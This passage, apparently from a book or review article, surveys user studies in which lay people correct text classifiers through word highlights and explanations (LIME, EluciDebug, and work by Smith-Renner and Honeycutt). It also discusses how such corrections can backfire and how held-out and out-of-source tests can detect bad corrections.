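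In a second experiment, crowdworkers repaired the original classifier. Ten people each saw ten posts, with ten words per explanation, and marked the words to delete. The researchers retrained the classifier separately for each person, without the words that person had marked. Five new people then corrected each of the ten resulting classifiers, and another five corrected each of the next 50, so the third round produced 250 classifiers.

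Accuracy on the web pages rose over the three rounds, and it rose more when the program had selected the posts. The paper shows the gains only in a graph. People spent an average of 3.6 minutes per round, so each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of work. With selected posts, they removed an average of 200 words in total.

This is good evidence that lay users can remove obviously irrelevant words from a classifier. But the researchers chose data with a known fault, and no group removed words without seeing explanations. The experiment therefore can't show how much LIME contributed, or whether people would do as well with a classifier whose errors are less obvious.

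### Correcting an email program

People often want to make corrections they can't express by deleting a word. In *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) asked nine students to correct the labels on transcripts from a study of spreadsheet debugging and to explain their reasoning. The students believed a computer had chosen the labels. They often referred to phrases, whole passages or links between passages, such as a question and its answer. They also mentioned the presence of words about three times as often as their absence.

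*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, by Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), describes EluciDebug, an email program that accepts corrections to words. It sorts messages into two folders, hockey and baseball, using naive Bayes, a classifier that estimates how common each word is in each class. The estimate for a word is

(virtual count + actual count) / (total virtual count + total actual count)

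where the actual counts come from the labelled emails and each word's virtual count normally starts at 1. Users can add words, remove them, or drag a bar to change a word's virtual count.

Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which occur 100 times in total in the hockey emails, and four of those occurrences are "goal". With a virtual count of 1 for each word, it estimates the probability of "goal" in hockey emails as 5/110, or 4.5 per cent. If a user raises the virtual count of "goal" to 6, the estimate becomes 10/115, or 8.7 per cent. Each "goal" in a new email then adds about 0.65 more to the log-odds of "hockey". As the user labels more emails, the program raises the virtual count in proportion so that the correction doesn't fade.

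The 77 participants, who had little or no programming experience, had 30 minutes to improve a classifier trained on ten emails. One group could only label emails, while the other could also see and edit the words the classifier used.

| Average per person | Labels only | Words and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Emails labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Words added | – | 34.5 |
| Words removed | – | 8.2 |
| Word weights adjusted | – | 18.3 |
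| F1 score of the classifier they worked on | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 score with all words, trained on labels alone | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Editing words produced a better classifier with fewer actions, but the labels-only group's classifier could use just ten words at a time. When Kulesza and colleagues later trained classifiers on every word in the labelled emails, the labels-only group's classifiers performed best. This comparison left out the other group's word edits, so it doesn't show what such edits would add to a classifier with a full vocabulary. It does show that labelling may be the better use of a person's time when labels are quick to give. Editing words is more useful when there are few emails to label, such as when someone has just started a new folder.

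People who had edited words also scored 52 per cent higher on a test of how the classifier worked. Most of the difference came from questions about words with no obvious link to a topic. However, only this group had a list of the classifier's important words during the test, so part of their higher score may have come from looking up answers.

### Explanations without a way to respond

Highlights can annoy users who have no way to correct what they see. In *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues ran two experiments with 180 crowdworkers each. Participants reviewed 20 emails that a naive Bayes classifier had sorted into hockey and baseball. The classifier was 76.5 per cent accurate in the first experiment and 94.4 per cent in the second.

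Half of the participants saw three highlighted words per email. In each half, some participants could not give feedback, some confirmed or corrected the label, and the rest named three words that should count towards the right label. The classifier did not change during the task, so the ratings reflect the experience of giving feedback rather than its effect on the classifier.

With the poor classifier, highlights made people more frustrated, less trusting and less willing to use it. Both kinds of feedback reduced frustration and increased trust. People who saw highlights but could not respond therefore had the worst experience. Most of their frustration seems to have come from seeing how poor the classifier was. It was wrong a quarter of the time, so lower trust in it is not necessarily bad.

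With the good classifier, neither highlights nor feedback significantly affected frustration. But people who had to name words without seeing highlights trusted the classifier less than people who had neither highlights nor feedback. Smith-Renner and colleagues recommend offering explanations and detailed feedback together.

After the experiments, the researchers applied each person's feedback to the classifier. They raised each named word's weight by 20 per cent for the chosen class and lowered it by 20 per cent for the other.

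| Classifier | Before feedback | After label feedback | After word feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| Good | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

The improvements with and without highlights differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. In this task, the useful corrections came from people's knowledge of hockey and baseball, not from inspecting the classifier. Highlights probably matter more when the fault is a word like "Posting", which nobody would think to mention without seeing it highlighted.

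Many people also expected the classifier to improve when they had no reason to. Of those who had given the poor classifier no feedback, 53 per cent thought it would now correctly label an email it had previously got wrong.

### Corrections that changed nothing

The July 2026 study by Honeycutt and colleagues suggests that users can't reliably judge whether their corrections are working. In two experiments, one with 144 crowdworkers and one with 94 computing students, participants reviewed three rounds of 15 passages that a naive Bayes classifier had assigned to history or computer science textbooks. The program highlighted the five words that had contributed most to each prediction.

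One group gave no feedback. Another corrected the labels and rated the words, and a third also revised the list of five words. The researchers told the last two groups that the classifier would learn from their feedback between rounds and made them wait 45 seconds each time. The classifier did not change, and its accuracy was 80 per cent in every round.

The type of feedback had no significant effect on trust, on how accurate people thought the classifier was, or on how relevant they found its words. In both experiments, people's estimates of the classifier's accuracy rose from the first round to the last. This also happened in the group that gave no feedback, so believing that the updates helped can't fully explain the rise. People may have grown used to the classifier's reasoning.

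In a separate experiment on finding faces in photographs, estimated accuracy fell over time instead. People who corrected the boxes around faces also thought the system had changed more for the worse than people who only marked its answers right or wrong did. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting a box feels like fixing an obvious mistake, whereas choosing important words is partly a matter of opinion. The tasks differed in other ways too, so this remains a hypothesis. The paper's abstract states that feedback lowered trust in the image task, but its analysis found no significant difference.

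### When the correction makes things worse

Users correct what looks wrong to them, so an unfaithful highlight may lead them to correct a word that the classifier doesn't use. In the "Monty Python" example, COVAR highlights "Monty" even though its weight is zero. Striking out "Monty" doesn't change the classifier, which still relies on "Python".

A faithful highlight can lead to a more harmful correction if the highlighted word is useful but looks wrong. A user who sees "problems" highlighted as a positive sign in product reviews may well remove it, even though satisfied customers often write "no more problems". Without the word, the classifier may mislabel short reviews that contain little other evidence.

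Agreement between users does not protect against this. In the newsgroup experiment, 174 of the 200 removed words were each marked by at least half of the users. Ribeiro and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that users were converging on similar, correct models. Their web-page test supports that for the newsgroup data, but people would probably also agree that "problems" is negative.

None of these experiments measured how often lay users remove useful words. Smith-Renner and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which user feedback made a system perform worse, one on news recommendations and the other on choosing words for sentiment analysis. Kulesza and colleagues also warn that feedback can make a system worse, and EluciDebug has unlimited undo for this reason, though users will only undo a harmful correction if they notice the harm. EluciDebug also shows how many messages contain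 a word, so that users can see when a word they want to add is too rare to help.

### What a held-out test can catch

A developer can detect many bad corrections by running the old and new classifiers on labelled texts that the user never saw. Only the predictions that change affect the comparison. Suppose a correction changes 40 of 1,000 predictions, 26 from wrong to right and 14 from right to wrong. Accuracy rises by 1.2 percentage points. But a split at least this uneven would occur about 8 per cent of the time even if the correction were equally likely to fix or break a prediction, so the developer would need more texts to be confident of an improvement.

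The test also shows when a user has corrected a word that the classifier never used. If striking out "Monty" leaves every probability the same, the highlight was misleading. This check works only if the program changes just that word's weight, because retraining can alter other weights as well.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how removing a rare word affects the model. If "Clint" occurs in three of the 1,000 reviews, removing it can hardly change the accuracy across all of them. The developer should collect more reviews that contain the name and test the model on those separately.

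A more serious problem is that held-out texts from the same source usually contain the same shortcuts as the training data. According to *LIME*, a web page about the software, one revealing word appears in almost 20 per cent of the newsgroup test posts but in only two of the Christian ones, so a classifier that relies on the word will do well on this test. Removing many such words raised accuracy on web pages by almost 12 points but lowered it on held-out posts from 94.0 to 88.6 per cent. A developer who trusted the held-out result would have undone the correction.

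The developer therefore needs labelled texts from another source, such as reviews from a different site or of films released later. If accuracy falls on the original test set but rises on the new texts, the user has probably removed a shortcut. If it falls on both, the word the user removed was probably useful, and the program should restore it. When users make many corrections, the developer should set aside some texts from each source for a single final test, because a correction chosen for its score on a test set may have scored well partly by chance.
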